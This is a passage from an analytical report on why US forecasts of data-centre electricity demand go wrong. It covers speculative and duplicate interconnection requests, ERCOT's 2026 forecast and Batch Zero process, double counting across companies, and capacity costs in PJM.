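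Anchoring explains peak-load forecasts only up to about 2023. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2023* (2023) shows planners raising expected growth to 0.9% a year, after a decade at about 0.5%, and warns that even this was probably too low. Planners used to flat demand would be expected to forecast too little growth. Yet Grid Strategies later judged the data-centre part of the 2025 forecasts to be about 25 GW too high, even though demand was speeding up. By then planners were relying much less on past demand and much more on customers' requests to connect.

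## Speculative grid connection requests and the Texas forecast of 2026

A planner who forecasts demand from customers' connection requests has to guess how many of those customers will build anything. In Texas, requests to connect large loads had reached about 438 GW by 21 May 2026, according to ERCOT (2026). That was about five times the highest demand the state's main grid had ever served.

### Why developers request power for projects they may never build

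Some companies build data centres for their own use, while other developers assemble a site and then look for a technology company to lease or buy it. For these developers, filing an interconnection request costs very little compared with the price of a data centre, and it holds a place in line. Grid operators have traditionally studied requests one after another, so earlier requests may use up the spare capacity on nearby lines before a late applicant's turn comes. Land with a grid connection on the way is also worth more to a buyer in a hurry.

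A developer who cares only about money should file whenever the chance of success is above

break-even chance = cost of filing ÷ gain if the project succeeds

As an invented example, suppose filing costs $100,000 and a connection would add $10 million to the value of the land. Filing is then profitable on average if the chance of success is above 1%. A developer can sensibly file for a project with a 3% chance without misleading anyone, but a forecaster would be wrong to count that project as certain.

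Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* notes that a project can have land, an announced size and an interconnection request, but no financing, customer or finished engineering. Wilson and Meyer write that data-centre requests often come with incomplete engineering plans and very tight schedules. Large technology firms also plan many sites at once, cancel some as their plans change, and may file requests for the same project with several utilities.

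A long queue encourages more requests, because a place in line is worth more when the wait is longer. ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* reports that ERCOT received 225 large-load requests in 2025, under a process designed for 40 to 50. Henry's *Large Load Update* reports that the demand under study rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW in eleven months of that year. Eighty of the projects were larger than 1 GW.

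### From requested megawatts to expected load

In a December 2025 study for the Energy Systems Integration Group, an association of grid engineers, Wilson and Meyer recommend that forecasters use five measures for every large load. Four of them determine a project's expected load in a given year. A planner multiplies the requested megawatts by the chance that the project is completed (project realization), the share of requested power it will draw (load realization), and the share of its ramp-up finished by that year. This last share depends on when the project starts taking power (energization date) and how fast its use then grows (load ramping). The fifth measure, load factor, converts the peak into energy use.

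The example below uses a request for 100 MW starting in January 2028, with use growing evenly to its full level over two years. ERCOT measured the first two fractions, and the 180-day delay is its average. The 82% load factor was reported for large data centres in Virginia.

| Measure | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Project realization | 55.4% chance of completion | 55.4 MW |
| Load realization | Draws 49.8% of the power requested | 27.6 MW at full operation |
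| Energization date | Starts in mid-2028, six months late | |
| Load ramping | A quarter of the way to full use by the end of 2028 | 6.9 MW at the end of 2028 |
| Load factor | 82% | 0.2 TWh a year at full operation |

A forecaster who took the request at face value would have expected 50 MW at the end of 2028, about seven times as much.

Multiplying the fractions is valid only if no two of them discount for the same thing. ERCOT calculated the 55.4% by checking how many of the projects due to start in 2024 had started by February 2025. Late projects therefore counted as failures, so also applying a 180-day delay partly discounts for lateness twice. The 49.8% has a similar flaw, because ERCOT compared requested power with peak use at data centres due to start between 2022 and 2024, some of which were probably still ramping up.

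The 49.8% figure also rests on little data. In *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations*, Butler (2025) listed data centres approved for 2,805 MW that had drawn at most 1,397 MW. The list leaves out areas served by city-owned utilities and cooperatives. A year later, ERCOT's *March TAC Report* (2026) put the approved total for large loads of all kinds, including cryptocurrency mines, at 9,042 MW and their combined peak use at 3,883 MW, or 43% of the approved total. The similar percentages are reassuring, but neither draws on much data from gigawatt-scale AI sites.

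An expected value also describes a group of projects better than it describes a single project. In the example, the data centre will eventually draw either about 50 MW or nothing. Across 100 such projects the expected total is 2,760 MW, and if they succeed or fail independently, the actual total will typically be within about 250 MW of that. But a fall in AI spending would affect all 100 at once, so the errors would not cancel. The California Energy Commission (2026) therefore publishes several data-centre scenarios, because it doesn't know how many projects developers will complete or what longer-term market conditions will be.

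### ERCOT's forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In its *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025), ERCOT divided proposed large loads into those with contracts and those with officer letters. A contract is an agreement that all parties have signed, with a financial commitment in place. In an officer letter, an executive of the local utility vouches for a project that has no signed agreement. ERCOT (2025) explained to planners that April that a state law required it to accept these letters as reasonable, although it had little data to check them.

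ERCOT's forecast of peak demand in 2031 depended heavily on which requests it counted. Counting every inquiry that utilities reported would have put the peak at 340 GW. Counting only requests backed by contracts or officer letters gave 218 GW, which fell to 145 GW after ERCOT applied its delay and two discounts.

ERCOT then changed the discounts it used for planning new transmission lines. In June 2025 the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's regulator, approved a version that dropped the delay and counted contracted projects in full, which raised the forecast 2031 peak to 150–156 GW (Haesler, 2025, *2025 RTP Load Update*). A data centre with a contract for 100 MW therefore counted as 49.8 MW in April and 100 MW in June, though nothing about the project had changed.

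In 2026 a newer state law, Senate Bill 6, required utilities to report every medium and large load in their pipeline, even projects that a customer had only discussed with them, according to Energy Central's *ERCOT says Texas demand could quadruple but cautions forecast may be inflated*. On 15 April, ERCOT (2026) published the resulting forecast, a peak of 367,790 MW in 2032. The record was then 85,508 MW, set in August 2023. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, said in the same announcement that the company believed the forecast was too high.

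Energy Central reports that ERCOT's base forecast reaches only about 111 GW without the pipeline of proposed projects. Those projects made up about 257 GW, or 70% of the total, and data centres alone accounted for 228 GW. The same forecast put the 2029 peak at 278 GW, twice the 138.9 GW that ERCOT had reported to federal regulators a year earlier for 2030. Developers had filed many more requests in the meantime, but much of the revision came from counting in full the requests that ERCOT had previously discounted or left out. The Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026) points out that Texas has neither the power plants nor the transmission lines to serve 367 GW by 2032.

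The forecast put the peak for 2026, its first year, at 112 GW, while ERCOT's separate estimate for that summer was 90.5 to 98 GW, as Utility Dive reported in April. The highest peak by early September was 91 GW, on 22 July, according to US Energy Information Administration figures cited by Utility Dive. That was 21 GW below the forecast, which was published two months before the summer began. The record had risen by about 5.5 GW, roughly a fifth of the 26.5 GW rise in the forecast.

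The Energy Information Administration attributed the high demand to sustained heat, so in a typical summer the peak would have been lower and the forecast would have missed by more. The 2026 error is weaker evidence about the forecast for 2032, because some of the missing projects are late and will still connect. But no data centre that lacked a site or a customer in April could have been running by July, so ERCOT could have discounted many of these requests on the day it published the forecast. ERCOT said so itself, although the law required it to compile the number anyway.

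### Two ways to correct the forecast

A state rule allows ERCOT to adjust the forecast if it has evidence such as "actual historical realization rates", according to Texas Scorecard. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) summarises the two adjustment methods it offered the commission on 18 May 2026.

ERCOT measured a new realization rate for data centres and other computing loads, using a method that Woodfin (2026) explained to its board in *System Operations Update*. It took the loads that utilities had reported in 2025 as due to start by 1 March 2026 and used satellite images, its own grid measurements and its interconnection records to see which had begun taking power. It proposed applying the resulting rate to all computing loads in the new forecast. Neither Woodfin's slides nor the public notice gives the percentage.

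The rate, whatever it was, would probably have been too high for the 2026 list. The 2025 projects were backed by at least an officer letter, while utilities now also report projects that a customer has merely discussed. Projects due within a year are also usually further along than projects due in 2032. On the other hand, a data centre that started in April 2026 would count as a failure, which lowers the rate.

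Even a rough discount would have halved the published forecast for the 2032 peak. Applying the 27.6% from the worked example to all 257 GW of proposed projects leaves about 71 GW and gives a 2032 peak of 182 GW, which is twice the 2026 peak.

ERCOT preferred the other method, which was to wait for a study called Batch Zero. ERCOT would study all sufficiently advanced projects of 75 MW or more together instead of one by one. ERCOT (2026) describes three categories. "Base load" consists of mature projects that existing studies already cover, and these receive all the power they requested. For "studied load", ERCOT determines how much of each request the grid can serve. It defers everything else to a later batch.

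Under the process described in *CEO Update* (Vegas, 2026), ERCOT next allocates power to each project year by year and tells developers what they must pay. Projects stay in if their developers sign an agreement and make the financial commitment, and ERCOT automatically removes the rest. It then repeats the study with the remaining projects to decide which new lines they need.

On 18 June the commission chose Batch Zero and told ERCOT to base the forecast on the base-load category. ERCOT argued that this would be a firmer starting point because it would build transmission for the same projects that it counted in the forecast. The choice delayed the figures until mid-August at the earliest, so ERCOT skipped its May report on power reserves and its 2026 regional transmission plan.

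In June ERCOT expected a little over 100 GW to qualify for the study. By 28 July the total was about 205 GW (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*).

| Status on 28 July 2026 | Projects | Requested load | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 430 MW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 900 MW |
| Left out, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 GW | 430 MW |
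| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

The mature projects are about half the size of the ones with no qualifying study. A forecaster who multiplied every project's size by the same completion rate would therefore give too much weight to very large, early-stage proposals.

If ERCOT counts 65 to 90 GW of base load on top of its 111 GW base forecast, the 2032 peak would be 176 to 201 GW, excluding medium-sized loads. That range is consistent with *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years* (Cobler, 2026), published in late July. The range may still be too high. Some base-load projects are already running and may also be in the base forecast. Batch Zero tests whether a developer is committed to a project but does not estimate how much of the requested power the project will use. If these projects drew half of what they requested, like the data centres in ERCOT's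 earlier sample, the peak would be about 143 to 156 GW. Utility Dive reports that the consultancy Ascend Analytics forecasts 120 GW in 2030.

### The governor's audit

On 3 August, four days before ERCOT was due to sort the projects into categories, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the process. Patel (2026) reported in *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* that projects could lose access to the grid if they failed to disclose their owners, finances, water use and effects on the local community. ERCOT postponed the classification the same day and stopped approving new connections for data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

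ERCOT (2026) listed the evidence it wants in slides presented to the commission on 20 August. All developers must document their right to use the site, for example with a deed or a lease. Depending on the category, they may also have to declare that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times, signed binding construction contracts and confirmed who will use the power. Utilities must confirm that developers have posted financial security, and ERCOT may inspect sites due to connect before April 2027. It will disqualify projects that fail the check or don't reply.

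On 3 September, ERCOT told utilities how it had provisionally classified each project, but it warns in *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) that projects can still drop out. ERCOT also planned to survey more than 400 data centres (Weber 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). As of early December 2026, no audit results have been published. ERCOT is due to file its findings on 10 December, a week before the commission meets to discuss them.

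Texas therefore still has no corrected forecast for 2032, nearly eight months after the preliminary one. In the meantime, ERCOT has relied on older numbers, and its preliminary data for NERC's national reliability assessment, sent in the summer, used a placeholder that combined its base forecast with the previous year's forecast of large loads (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT's successive forecasts will show a jump to 368 GW, a partial return to 2025 figures and then a Batch Zero number. Most of those revisions will reflect changes in what the law and the regulator required ERCOT to count, so they will be weak evidence about whether its forecasters learn too slowly.

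### What deposits and contracts do to a queue

Requiring money up front raises the chance of success a project needs to be worth filing. In the invented example, filing was worthwhile if that chance was above 1%. If the developer also had to put down $5 million, which it would lose only if the project failed, the threshold would rise to about 34%, and most speculative projects would not be worth filing.

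Utilities that have made it more expensive to stay in the connection queue have seen large falls in prospective load. Exelon, a Chicago-based company that owns several utilities, announced on 30 July 2026 that its "high probability" data-centre load had dropped by nearly 40% to 11 GW, which implies about 18 GW before. Its chief financial officer, Jeanne Jones, credited new transmission service agreements with weeding out speculative projects (Howland 2026, *Exelon ‘high probability’ data center load falls 40%*). Exelon had already judged these projects likely to go ahead, so its "high probability" label was a poor guide to which customers would sign.

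In 2025, AEP Ohio began applying a tariff (a set of prices and conditions) that makes large new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The company said connection requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Wilson and Meyer also describe a utility that significantly cut its large-load forecast after regulators approved a tariff with development milestones. They conclude that such tariffs are making forecasts less uncertain.

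Projects that drop out of the queue are not necessarily speculative. A deposit screens out developers who are short of cash as well as those who are not serious. A small firm with a good site and a willing customer may be unable to post millions of dollars before it has a lease. Paperwork is an imperfect screen too. By 20 August ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the technical models that Batch Zero applicants had to submit, and only about 18% were acceptable the first time. Forty-seven projects totaling 20 GW had already missed the deadline to submit one. Some of those developers had probably given up, but others may just have been slow.

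ERCOT's pause on connections also delayed 17 large loads that had finished every other step and planned to draw 6.6 GW within five years. Three days after the governor's order, BloombergNEF warned that the audit could delay up to 49.8 GW of data-centre load and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel (2026), in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*. Delayed projects may still be built, but developers who can't wait may move to another state, and the audit itself would then lower the Texas forecast.

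The best way to tell whether a deposit removed speculative requests or drove away real projects is to track the projects that withdraw. If few of them are built anywhere within a few years, the deposit removed speculation, but if many reappear in other regions, it mostly moved demand elsewhere. The figures from Exelon and AEP Ohio are not yet enough to settle this.

Forecasters also have to replace their old realization rates when the rules change. Suppose developers will build 30 GW of a 100 GW queue, or 30%. A new deposit requirement then drives out 60 GW of speculative requests and 3 GW of real ones. Developers will build 27 GW of the remaining 37 GW, or 73%. A forecaster who applies the old 30% to the new queue will predict 11 GW, which is 16 GW too low. One who counts the new queue in full will be 10 GW too high. ERCOT's 55.4% and 49.8% come from projects that entered the Texas queue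 before Senate Bill 6, so they may be a poor fit for the projects that survive Batch Zero.

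## The same project counted more than once

A developer who intends to build one data centre can inflate forecasts of electricity demand by asking several utilities to supply it. Spending forecasts can also count a project more than once, because the same campus can appear in the published figures of its developer, a cloud company, an AI company and a chipmaker.

### Four filings for one data centre

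Suppose a developer plans one 500 MW data centre and requests power for it from four utilities, intending to build wherever power is available first. Each utility judges the project 50% likely to be built in its territory and adds 250 MW to its forecast. The regional total rises by 1,000 MW, although the developer will build at most 500 MW.

The four estimates can't all be right. The developer will choose at most one site, so the chances for the four sites can't add up to more than 100%, and here they add up to 200%. Each utility has probably estimated the chance that the project goes ahead somewhere. Its forecast needs a smaller number:

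chance in this territory = chance that the developer builds at all × chance that it chooses this territory

If the developer has a 50% chance of building and no preference among the sites, the chance in each territory is 12.5%.

| Method | Chance used by each utility | Each utility adds | Regional total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the request in full | 100% | 500 MW | 2,000 MW |
| Discount for failure only | 50% | 250 MW | 1,000 MW |
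| Discount for failure and for the other three filings | 12.5% | 62.5 MW | 250 MW |

Closer vetting by each utility doesn't correct the overcount. If all four check the developer's finances, find them sound and raise their estimates to 80%, the regional total becomes 1,600 MW. That is still four times the expected demand of 400 MW, because all four utilities are counting the same project.

A discount based on a utility's own record can account for duplicate requests. If 12.5% of past requests ended in a connection, that rate already reflects the projects that went elsewhere, and a planner who subtracts more for duplicates is discounting twice. ERCOT's 55.4% is this kind of rate, because a project that moved to another state would have counted as not started. But such a rate is reliable only while developers file as many requests per project as they used to. Suppose they build half of their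 projects and used to file each one twice, so that a quarter of requests ended in a connection. If they begin filing each project four times, only an eighth will, and a planner who keeps the old rate will forecast twice as many connections as actually occur.

The corrected figure is more useful to PJM, which buys generating capacity for its whole region, than to a utility deciding whether to build a substation for one 500 MW site. Xie and colleagues make the related point that errors about where large data centres will be built don't average out, because the centres cluster in a few places.

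### How common duplicates are

People in the industry agree that developers often file duplicate interconnection requests, but nobody appears to have published a count. Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in August 2026 that developers routinely file in several territories without intending to build all the projects, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). He gave no figure. The consultancy London Economics (2025) also lists duplicate requests among the reasons forecasts of data-centre demand tend to be too high, citing industry reports.

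Jason Carolan of the data-centre company Flexential told Latitude Media that the firm is often in talks with several power providers at once to see which request will succeed first. Industry insiders guessed that some companies have dozens of requests open. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, said that technology companies also receive several bids for the same project and take a while to notice.

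Some of this duplication is ordinary caution. Freed and former FERC commissioner Clements note that companies have long studied a handful of sites in parallel so that at least one meets all their criteria. They distinguish this from speculation by developers who have no customer, but both add to a utility's queue in the same way.

The available percentages don't show how many requests are duplicates. Techstrong IT reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that utilities will commit power to about 28% of the 1,066 GW that US data-centre developers have requested. That could happen if there were no duplicates and 72% of projects failed, or if every project succeeded and developers filed each one three to four times on average. The first would be a reason to doubt the industry's plans, while the second would only mean that the list of requests needs correcting. Latitude Media reports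 that nearly 30% of applications at one large utility were cancelled in 2024, but this figure has the same limitation, since customers may cancel because they have built elsewhere or because they have given up.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state's consumer advocate, compared the requested loads with the money available to build them. Its *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (2025) found that utilities in PJM's territory had asked to add about 32 GW of large loads by 2028. At roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, that would cost nearly $1 trillion, or about $320 billion a year. The four largest hyperscalers and OpenAI reportedly planned to spend about the same amount, $325 billion, on data centres in the whole United States in 2025, and PJM's region has about a fifth of the country's population.

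This is good evidence that the requests were too high in October 2025, though weaker than it looks. Population is a poor guide to where data centres are built, since PJM's region includes northern Virginia, the industry's largest cluster. The consensus for hyperscalers' 2026 capex has also since reached $794 billion worldwide. The comparison can't show how much of the excess came from duplicates, because speculative projects and overstated power needs would produce the same gap. Joe Bowring, whose firm monitors PJM's markets, said of the forecasts that "Nobody really knows" what is speculative and what is double-counted (Levy, 2025, *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place*).

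### What disclosure rules can catch

A regional planner could remove duplicates by matching requests across utilities, but developers often won't tell a utility where else they have applied. PJM told Levy that developers keep this quiet for competitive reasons. In November 2025, PJM pressed utilities to drop projects that hide duplicate requests, according to Muir's *‘Phantom’ data centres muddy forecasts for US power needs*. The article also quotes Duke Energy's chief financial officer, Brian Savoy, on the need to prevent "double, triple and quadruple counting".

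The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) requires a customer asking to connect more than 75 MW to tell the utility whether it is pursuing a "substantially similar" request whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw the current one. The customer may leave out or anonymise sensitive details. Utilities may pass the information only to the state's regulator and to ERCOT, which can therefore compare requests across the state, as no single utility can.

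The law covers duplicate requests only within Texas, although the bill as introduced covered those "inside or outside this state". A developer who requests power in both Abilene and Columbus, Ohio, doesn't have to disclose the Columbus request. If neither ERCOT nor PJM learns of the other request, both can count the project. Grid Strategies' national total can't correct for this, because it adds up federal filings that give each area's demand but don't list projects.

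Under the regulator's proposed rule, customers would make this disclosure when they sign an intermediate agreement with the utility, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*. Many early-stage requests, which are the most likely to be duplicates, would therefore enter a forecast like ERCOT's of 2026 before anyone had to disclose them. The governor's audit, which requires developers to name their owners, should make duplicate requests easier to match and could produce the first real count of them for one state.

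### One campus in four companies' figures

Double counting of money is easiest to see at a single site. The developer Crusoe is building a 1.2 GW campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. The *Financial Times* reported in May 2025 that Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl had raised $15 billion to build it and that Oracle had agreed to lease it for 15 years. Oracle planned to fill it with about $40 billion of Nvidia chips and rent the computing power to OpenAI.

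The buildings and chips therefore cost about $55 billion. The table shows how the same $55 billion could appear in the companies' figures. It assumes that Oracle's lease is worth what the site cost to build, and that OpenAI pays Oracle just enough to cover the site and the chips. Actual payments would be higher because they would also cover interest, running costs and profit.

| Company | What its figures include | Amount |
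|---|---|---|
| Crusoe and Blue Owl | Construction | $15 billion |
| Oracle | Lease of the site | $15 billion |
| Oracle | Purchase of chips | $40 billion |
| Nvidia | Orders, and later sales, of chips | $40 billion |
| OpenAI | Commitment to buy computing power | $55 billion |
| Sum | | $165 billion |

Adding up the announcements would give a total three times the actual investment, even though each figure correctly describes that company's own business. Forecasters can avoid this the way statisticians do for GDP, by counting the final purchase and leaving out the sales along the way. For Abilene, that means counting the buildings and the chips.

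Company-wide totals can also be double-counted. Moody's counts $1 trillion of future leases. Any finance leases among them will enter some companies' capex when they begin, so a forecaster who adds the $1 trillion to a capex forecast may count those leases twice.

Power figures can overlap too. Crusoe lists the 1.2 GW Abilene site among its projects, and the site is also part of Stargate, the 10 GW, $500 billion programme that OpenAI, Oracle and the investor SoftBank announced. A forecaster who adds Stargate's 10 GW to a list of individual projects that includes Abilene counts the site twice. The grid may also have to supply less than 1.2 GW, because the site has permits for about 360 MW of gas turbines, according to Xie and colleagues. At full load, the grid must supply about 840 MW if the turbines run routinely, but it must be ready to supply all 1,200 MW if they only provide backup.

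Layered figures also mislead when nobody adds them together. At Abilene, Oracle's capex forecast, Nvidia's orders, Crusoe's pipeline and OpenAI's commitments all depend on OpenAI's plans, so a rise in all four is not four independent pieces of evidence that demand is growing. If OpenAI expected to need less computing power, analysts would have to revise all four down together.

### When suppliers pay their customers

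Following the payments back from the final customer normally separates the layers, but this is harder when a supplier finances the customer, because some of the money returns to the supplier. In September 2025 Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems. The next month the chipmaker AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with 6 GW of chips and gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at a nominal price as it installed the chips.

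Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which then orders $35 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $35 billion of orders and the AI company reports $10 billion of new funding. Both figures are accurate, but only $25 billion of the money for the chips has to come from lenders, other investors and the AI company's customers. An analyst who treats the chipmaker's investment as independent evidence that demand will last is relying partly on the seller's confidence in its own product.

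The chips in this example are real and will use electricity, so supplier finance doesn't necessarily make a forecast of next year's power demand too high, but it does make later years harder to forecast. If the AI company's revenue disappoints, the chipmaker loses orders and part of its investment at the same time, and has less money to support other customers. Telecoms equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent to their customers in the late 1990s, and lost both orders and money they had lent when the carriers failed.

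Announced amounts are also poor guides to what suppliers will pay, because a letter of intent usually binds neither side. Nvidia's letter of intent with OpenAI was for up to $100 billion, but its part of the funding round OpenAI announced in February 2026 was $30 billion. A forecaster who had entered the full $100 billion would have had to revise the forecast even if the number of chips delivered hadn't changed.

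### Counting chips and buildings

One way to avoid all these problems is to count physical things instead of requests and contracts. A chip ships once, however many companies mention it in their accounts, and a developer who files for the same project in four territories builds it in only one. Projections based on chip shipments therefore avoid double counting from both duplicate filings and layered commitments.

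The research institute Epoch AI does the same for buildings in its *Frontier Data Centers* database. Its researchers combine satellite images with construction permits and company statements, and estimate a site's power partly from the cooling equipment visible outside. The method works even when the owner discloses little, and it shows delays a company may not have announced.

Both methods miss a lot. Shipment data often don't show where the buyer installed the chips, and they prevent double counting only if the forecaster counts deliveries rather than orders. Orders can be duplicated just as connection requests can, because buyers in a shortage order more than they need from several suppliers and cancel the extra orders later. In 2001 Cisco, which makes network equipment, wrote off more than $2 billion of inventory after its orders, which customers had partly inflated in this way, collapsed.

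Satellite images show a building's size and cooling but not how many chips are inside or how heavily they are used, and a finished hall can be empty. Epoch AI's database focuses on the largest sites. At its launch in November 2025, Epoch estimated that these sites held about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. That estimate depends on shipment data, so satellite images and shipment data are not fully independent checks on each other.

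Neither method can forecast far enough ahead for a grid planner, because power plants take longer to build than data centres. Today's images show much of next year's demand, but most of the data centres that a plant ordered today would serve are still only requests and contracts.

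## Incentives, unequal costs of error and limits on construction

A forecast can still be wrong after a planner removes every speculative and duplicate request. The companies that supply the numbers may benefit from high or low ones, and planners may deliberately overestimate demand because blackouts cost more than spare power plants. Builders may also be unable to keep up with demand.

### Who gains from a high or a low number

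State regulators let an electric utility recover the cost of what it builds from its customers, plus a profit on the money its shareholders invested. Suppose shareholders fund half of a $2 billion power plant and the regulator allows them a 10% return. The plant then earns them about $100 million in its first year. Utilities usually justify such a plant with a forecast of rising demand, so they have a reason to forecast high. According to a study by the group PowerLines, summarised in Development Docket (2026), 51 investor-owned utilities plan $1.4 trillion of capital spending up to 2030.

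The evidence that this incentive inflates forecasts is weak. Utilities had the same incentive in the two decades after 1983, but their forecasts in that period were too low. More recent evidence is mixed. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report by New Jersey's utility regulator, includes PJM's comparison of its large-load forecasts for summer 2025 with actual loads. Actual loads were 14% above forecast around Chicago and 12% above in Dominion's Virginia territory, but 12% below at New Jersey's largest utility and 2% below at AEP. In three other areas, none of the forecast large loads appeared. Dominion owns power plants and would profit from building more, yet its forecast was too low.

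In PJM, the owners of existing power plants gain most directly from a high forecast because they collect the higher prices, but they don't write the forecast. Many utilities there own only wires. Constellation Energy expects about $2.2 billion from PJM's July 2026 auction of generating capacity, according to Utility Dive's *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (2026). The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade group, argues that the current market rewards plant owners and "fails to attract sufficient new supply". Utilities therefore see too little supply as the greater danger. That argument also serves the utilities' interests, because Exelon and others want permission to build their own plants.

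Developers gain from requesting large connections, because requests are cheap to file and a bigger requested connection makes a site worth more to a tenant or lender. The requests pending at AEP Ohio in 2024 would have more than tripled its peak load, as Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg note in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand*.

Technology companies have the opposite incentive when they give guidance. A company that announces $200 billion of capital spending and spends $170 billion may lead investors to suspect weak demand. Executives therefore have a reason to announce only what they are fairly sure to spend. Between January and October 2026, the midpoint of the combined guidance of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose from $505 billion to $560 billion, and none of the three lowered its range. But higher component prices explain part of that rise, and Microsoft has spent sometimes more and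 sometimes less than its quarterly guidance.

These incentives would make power forecasts too high and spending forecasts too low, which has been the pattern since 2023. Speculative requests and anchoring would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the pattern how much the incentives contribute.

### When a planner should aim above the middle

Let c_u be the cost of each gigawatt planned too little, and c_o the cost of each gigawatt planned too much. Adding a gigawatt to the plan saves c_u if demand turns out to be above the plan and wastes c_o if it doesn't. The planner should keep adding until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

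c_u × P(demand above plan) = c_o × P(demand below plan)

Because the two probabilities add up to 1, this gives

P(demand below plan) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best plan is therefore a quantile, a level that demand has a given chance of staying below. Suppose each missing gigawatt costs $300 million a year and each surplus one costs $100 million. The planner should then choose the level that demand growth has a 75% chance of staying below. If demand growth follows a bell curve with a median of 10 GW and a standard deviation of 4 GW, that level is 12.7 GW. The expected cost is about $510 million a year when planning for 12.7 GW, compared with $640 million when planning for 10 GW.

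A reader who mistakes the 12.7 GW for a forecast of the average will find it too high three times out of four. Its revisions will also look biased. In the table, the planner's median never changes, but uncertainty shrinks as the target year approaches, so the planner's figure keeps falling.

| Years before target | Standard deviation | Median | Plan | Revision to plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 GW | 10 GW | 12.7 GW | |
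| 3 | 2 GW | 10 GW | 11.3 GW | −1.3 GW |
| 1 | 1 GW | 10 GW | 10.7 GW | −0.7 GW |

The plan falls predictably, so it would fail Nordhaus's test even though the planner made no mistake. If the planner also published the median, readers could apply the test to the median instead.

Adding up cautious plans can exaggerate the caution. Suppose ten utilities each expect demand to grow by 1 GW, with a standard deviation of 0.5 GW, and each plans for a level that growth has a 25% chance of exceeding. Their plans add up to 13.4 GW. If their errors are independent, total growth has only about a 2% chance of exceeding that. If an AI boom or bust moves all ten together, the chance stays at 25%.

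Planners can also allow for the same risk twice. PJM buys enough capacity to cover the forecast peak plus a reserve, currently 20%, for breakdowns and extreme weather. If utilities have already raised their forecasts to be safe, PJM adds the reserve on top of that increase.

Dong, Talkington and Xie (2026), in *Transmission Expansion with Large, Discrete Data Center Realization Uncertainty*, compared ways of planning power lines in a simplified model of the Mid-Atlantic grid. Developers might build 3 GW data centres at any of seven sites. The model charges $10,000 for each megawatt-hour the grid fails to deliver. The table gives average annual costs over 397 sets of probabilities.

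| Planning rule | Spending on lines | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Build for every project | $43.6 million | $43.6 million |
| Build only for projects at least 80% likely | $7.6 million | $499 million |
| Weigh every outcome by its probability | $26.4 million | $31.1 million |

Dropping the less likely projects was by far the most expensive choice, because some of them went ahead and the grid couldn't serve them. Building for everything was much closer to the best plan. That result depends on the price of a shortage and assumes that the grid must serve every data centre that gets built. A utility that can make a data centre wait for its connection, or cut its supply in an emergency, has a much smaller c_u and should plan for less.

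### What a high forecast costs in PJM

PJM pays power plants in advance to be available in a given year, and it uses its peak-load forecast to decide how much capacity to buy. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the results of its recent auctions.

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
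| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

A price cap held down the results of the last three auctions. PJM estimates that without it the latest price would have been $554.72 and the total $29.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions to data centres, as reported in Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). The $29.4 billion includes existing data centres, so only part of it would be the cost of forecasting too high.

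At $325 per megawatt per day, a surplus gigawatt costs about $119 million a year. But when supply is short, a small increase in forecast demand raises the price of every gigawatt. Lahvis and colleagues report the monitor's finding that including large-load additions in the 2026/27 auction raised the amount of capacity bought by 0.7% and the total bill by 82.1%. The added capacity was about 0.9 GW, worth about $110 million at the auction price, but the bill rose by $7.3 billion.

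Most of that money goes from customers to the owners of existing plants, so it costs customers much more than it costs the economy as a whole. A regulator who cares mainly about household bills would use a higher c_o than an engineer who counts only wasted equipment, and would plan for less. If c_o rose to equal c_u, the best plan would be the median.

Forecasting too low also does harm. PJM's last two auctions ended 6.5 GW and 6.8 GW short of its reliability target. PJM says this means smaller reserves and more risk, though not necessarily blackouts. The monitor and state consumer advocates think the present forecasts are the larger problem. In November 2026 they urged PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast, as Howland (2026) reported in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*.

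### Wanted by 2030, connected later

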